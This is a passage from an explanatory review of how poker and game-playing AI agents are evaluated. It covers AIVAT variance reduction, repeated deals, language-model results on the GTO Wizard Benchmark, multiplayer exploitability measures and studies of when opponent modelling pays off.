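The corruption test has the opposite problem of results that are too regular for samples of this size. A straight line fits all five win rates to within 0.4 BB/100, though luck alone should scatter them by about 9 BB/100. Independent samples would normally need several million hands per win rate to line up this well. Xia and colleagues may have played more hands than they state or reduced the noise in some way, but they don't describe either.

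Language models also played Slumbot, a strong heads-up program, for just 100 hands each. GPT-5 mini won 235.5 BB/100, but it lost 94.9 BB/100 in the far larger *Game Arena* test.

### Removing luck from the results

The most common remedy is AIVAT, which Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, introduced for games with hidden information. It starts from the actual result and adds a correction for each card dealt and each random choice by a player whose policy the evaluator knows:

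correction = average estimated value before the event − estimated value after it

A lucky card raises the estimated value, so its correction is negative. An unlucky one has a positive correction.

Take the earlier Kuhn match-up against an opponent who never bets or calls. The first player's equilibrium policy with α = 1/3 averages −1/3 of a chip with the jack, 0 with the queen and 1 with the king, or 2/9 overall. If the evaluator knows these values, the corrections are:

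| Hand | Result | Own card | Opponent's card | Own action | Corrected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| King, bets | +1 | −7/9 | 0 | 0 | 2/9 |
| Queen against jack, passes | +1 | +2/9 | −1 | 0 | 2/9 |
| Queen against king, passes | −1 | +2/9 | +1 | 0 | 2/9 |
| Jack, bets | +1 | +5/9 | 0 | −4/3 | 2/9 |
| Jack, passes | −1 | +5/9 | 0 | +2/3 | 2/9 |

Every hand gives the correct average, so one hand would be enough. In a larger game the evaluator has only rough estimates of these values, so some luck remains. But each correction still averages zero, so bad estimates make the result noisier without biasing it. AIVAT also averages over the other cards that the known player could have held. It can't correct for opponents' random choices unless the evaluator also knows their policies.

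When Burch and colleagues applied AIVAT to heads-up no-limit hold'em using one player's policy, the standard deviation fell from about 130 to 40 big blinds per 100 hands, so an evaluator needs about a tenth as many hands. Correcting for the cards alone reduced the standard deviation by only 18%.

Pluribus lost 7.0 BB/100 to the professionals, but with AIVAT its estimated result was a win of 4.8, with a standard error of 2.5. Brown and Sandholm concluded that Pluribus was the better player. With the same reduction in noise, Xia and colleagues would need about 39,000 hands per agent to confirm a difference of 3.6, and 2 million to confirm a difference of 0.5. They could use AIVAT because they have access to ISO's action probabilities.

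The estimated values must not depend on the hands under evaluation. Kim and Sandholm deliberately broke this rule by fitting the values to the Pluribus records. One set of values made all 14 players appear to win more than 200 BB/100. With other values, they could "prove" that each player was winning and also that the same player was losing. They therefore recommend fixing the values before looking at the results.

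### Playing the same deals twice

Another remedy is to repeat the same deals. In a heads-up match, two players can play each deal twice and swap cards the second time, so good cards help both equally. Researchers can also give two agents the same seats, cards and opponents, then compare their results, as Caen and colleagues did with StratFormer.

Repeated deals suit an oracle comparison especially well. When the prediction is right, the routed agent and the oracle use the same learner, so they get the same result if the cards and all the players' random choices are also the same. Only mispredicted hands can then differ and add noise to the comparison. With a misprediction rate of 3%, measuring an oracle gap of 0.5 BB/100 would take roughly 800,000 hands instead of 26 million, before any correction by AIVAT. This assumes that opponents don't react to earlier hands, because a single misprediction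 could otherwise change the rest of the match.

Needing fewer hands also makes it affordable to test large language models. *PokerSkill* (2026) puts the cost of play by leading models at $70 to $300 per 1,000 hands. At those prices, 26 million hands would cost $1.8 million to $7.8 million per agent.

### Luck in the GTO Wizard Benchmark

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) used AIVAT to test language models against GTO Wizard AI, a heads-up program that approximates equilibrium play. This program had beaten Slumbot by 19.4 BB/100 over 150,000 hands. GPT-5 mini beat Slumbot at about twelve times that rate, but over only 100 hands. Each language model played 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI. The table shows some of the results from March 2026, in BB/100.

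| Model | Chips won | After AIVAT | Standard error after AIVAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −26.3 | −16.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | +29.1 | −17.8 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +20.9 | −20.4 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.4 | −30.8 | 2.3 |

Measured by chips won, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 beat the program, and GPT-5.4 finished 55 BB/100 ahead of GPT-5.3. After the correction, all four models lost to the program, and GPT-5.4 was 1.8 BB/100 behind GPT-5.3, a difference too small to be meaningful.

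Provost and colleagues estimate that AIVAT reduces the number of hands needed by a factor of ten. *PokerSkill* gives a factor of 30 for the same benchmark, compared with repeated deals. The 5,000 hands are therefore equivalent to between 50,000 and 150,000 ordinary hands.

The benchmark does not measure opponent modelling. Its program plays close to equilibrium against everyone, so it reveals plays that lose against any good opponent but doesn't exploit a player who bluffs or calls at the wrong rate. The Kuhn nit and maniac would score as highly as an equilibrium player on this kind of test. Provost and colleagues hope to add opponent modelling later, so that the benchmark can also detect wrong bluffing and calling rates.

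### Exploitability at a full table

Xia and colleagues report that context also made their agent harder to exploit. Exploitability was 7.6 mbb/h without context, 4.9 with predicted routing and 4.7 with the oracle. They don't explain how they calculated it, and the two-player definition doesn't carry over to six players.

That definition relies on the minimum that equilibrium play guarantees, and six-player games may offer no useful guarantee. *Game-theoretic analysis of Guts Poker* (2021) proves that in Guts, another betting game, the other players can together make any strategy lose. A researcher could instead let only one opponent try to exploit the agent, but the result would depend on how the remaining four play.

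*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021) defines NashConv, a measure for any number of players that adds up how much each could gain by switching to a best response while the others keep their policies. But the total describes all six policies together, so an agent's score could improve only because it faced different opponents.

Calculating an exact best response is also intractable in large games, even with two players (*Approximate exploitability*, 2020). Researchers can instead search for an opponent that beats the agent, as *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) did in a many-player board game. The opponent's gain is then only a lower bound on exploitability, because a better search might find a stronger opponent.

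Xia and colleagues' exploitability figures don't look like worst-case losses. GPT-4o lost 82 mbb/h to the opponents it played, but its listed exploitability is 12.5. A policy's average loss to its worst opponent can't be smaller than its average loss to ordinary opponents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B have the same mismatch. Luck may have exaggerated all three losses, but nobody can check the exploitability figures without a definition.

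Brown and Sandholm avoided the problem by judging Pluribus on whether it could consistently beat strong human players.

### When a wrong model is worse than none

Experiments in other games can vary a model's accuracy more directly. *Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?* (Goodman and Lucas, 2020) used Ground War, a strategy game in which two sides move forces between connected positions. Both players could see the whole map, so only the opponent's policy was unknown.

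They tested two planning methods, each with 50 simulations per decision:

- **Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS)** builds a tree of possible moves and spends more simulations on the promising ones.
- **A rolling horizon evolutionary algorithm (RHEA)** makes random changes to a plan of up to four actions and keeps the changes that improve it.

Both methods need to predict the opponent's moves. Without an opponent model, they assume that the opponent will make no new moves at all.

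The main opponent, H3, attacked only when it outnumbered the defenders by ten to one. Goodman and Lucas gave the planners models of H3 whose attack thresholds ranged from equal numbers to ten to one, and played 2,000 games with each. They then fixed the model and varied the opponent. RHEA with a model of H3 usually did better than RHEA without a model only if the real opponent required odds of at least nine to one. Against most other opponents, RHEA did better by assuming that the opponent would do nothing. MCTS was less sensitive to errors in the model, and every model they tried improved its results against H3.

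A tournament compared planners that had exactly the right model with planners that had none. The table gives some of the win rates over 500 games. H0 and H5 both attack at odds of three to one but have different priorities.

| Planner | Opponent | No model | Correct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHEA | H0 | 62.8% | 65.4% |
| RHEA | H3 | 53.2% | 57.0% |
| MCTS | H0 | 53.4% | 63.4% |
| MCTS | H3 | 49.6% | 56.6% |
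| MCTS | H5 | 54.6% | 51.0% |

A correct model usually helped, and the loss against H5 is small enough that it could be chance. But over the whole tournament, RHEA won 57.0% of its games without a model and at most 53.9% with a fixed one. MCTS won 53.4% without a model and at most 51.9% with a fixed model of a specific opponent. MCTS did best, at 54.5%, when it used the same search to plan the opponent's moves and its own.

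Goodman and Lucas suspected that wrong models hurt RHEA's play more because its plans relied on predictions several moves ahead. A badly wrong model still hurt its play when they shortened the plans to a single action, so plan length explains only part of the difference. The effect of a prediction error therefore depends on how the agent uses the prediction. Their models were also never updated from the opponent's moves, and an agent that does this could correct some errors during play.

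### When a prediction adds something new

*When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2027), released in October 2026 ahead of the 2027 conference, tested a learned model that updates its prediction at every step. Two players compete for food on an 11 by 11 grid with walls, and each sees only the squares within a distance of two or five. A transformer uses the opponent's movements to map where the opponent is probably heading. The agent receives this map as an extra input but doesn't use it to choose among policies.

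Petran and Edelkamp trained agents with and without the map against a greedy opponent, which goes for the nearest food. They also tested the agents against a random forager, which picks any food, and a tracker, which sees the whole grid and tries to reach the food nearest the agent before the agent does. The table shows how many more of the seven pieces of food the agent with the map collected per game than the agent without it. The last column shows the same difference with the map blanked during testing.

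| Opponent | Sight | With map | Map blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 2 | +0.64 | −0.47 |
| Greedy | 5 | +0.41 | −0.07 |
| Random forager | 2 | +0.31 | −0.37 |
| Random forager | 5 | +0.52 | +0.28 |
| Tracker | 2 | +0.12 | −0.26 |
| Tracker | 5 | +0.02 | −0.10 |

The map helped against both foragers but made little difference against the tracker. Petran and Edelkamp explain that a forager's destination is new information to the agent, while the tracker's plans depend on the agent itself, which already knows where it is going. Each condition had only three training runs, so several of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

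Food supply mattered as well. On another grid, where five pieces of food lay close together, agents with and without the map did almost equally well whenever both trained successfully. Losing one piece there does little harm because another is nearby.

The prediction also made training more reliable. The results above come from a training method that uses the rewards from three steps at a time. With one step at a time and a sight of five, the agent without the map collected less than half the food expected in an even game. Adding the map raised the score by 1.50, and 0.84 of that gain remained when the researchers blanked the map. So the map helped the agent learn a better policy, in addition to any information it provided during play.

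The blanked results have the same weakness as the test of AlphaExploitem without its history, because the network had not trained with a blank input. The comparison agent was also at a disadvantage because it lacked the earlier observations that the transformer used to make the map. When both agents received estimates of where the food and the opponent were, the map's advantage against the greedy opponent fell from 0.96 to 0.04 with a sight of five, and from 0.90 to 0.60 with a sight of two. These figures combine both training methods. With good visibility, remembering where things were helped almost as much as predicting where the opponent would go.

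No agent in this study received the opponent's true destination. The results therefore show when a prediction was useful, but not how much more the agent could have won if the prediction had always been right.
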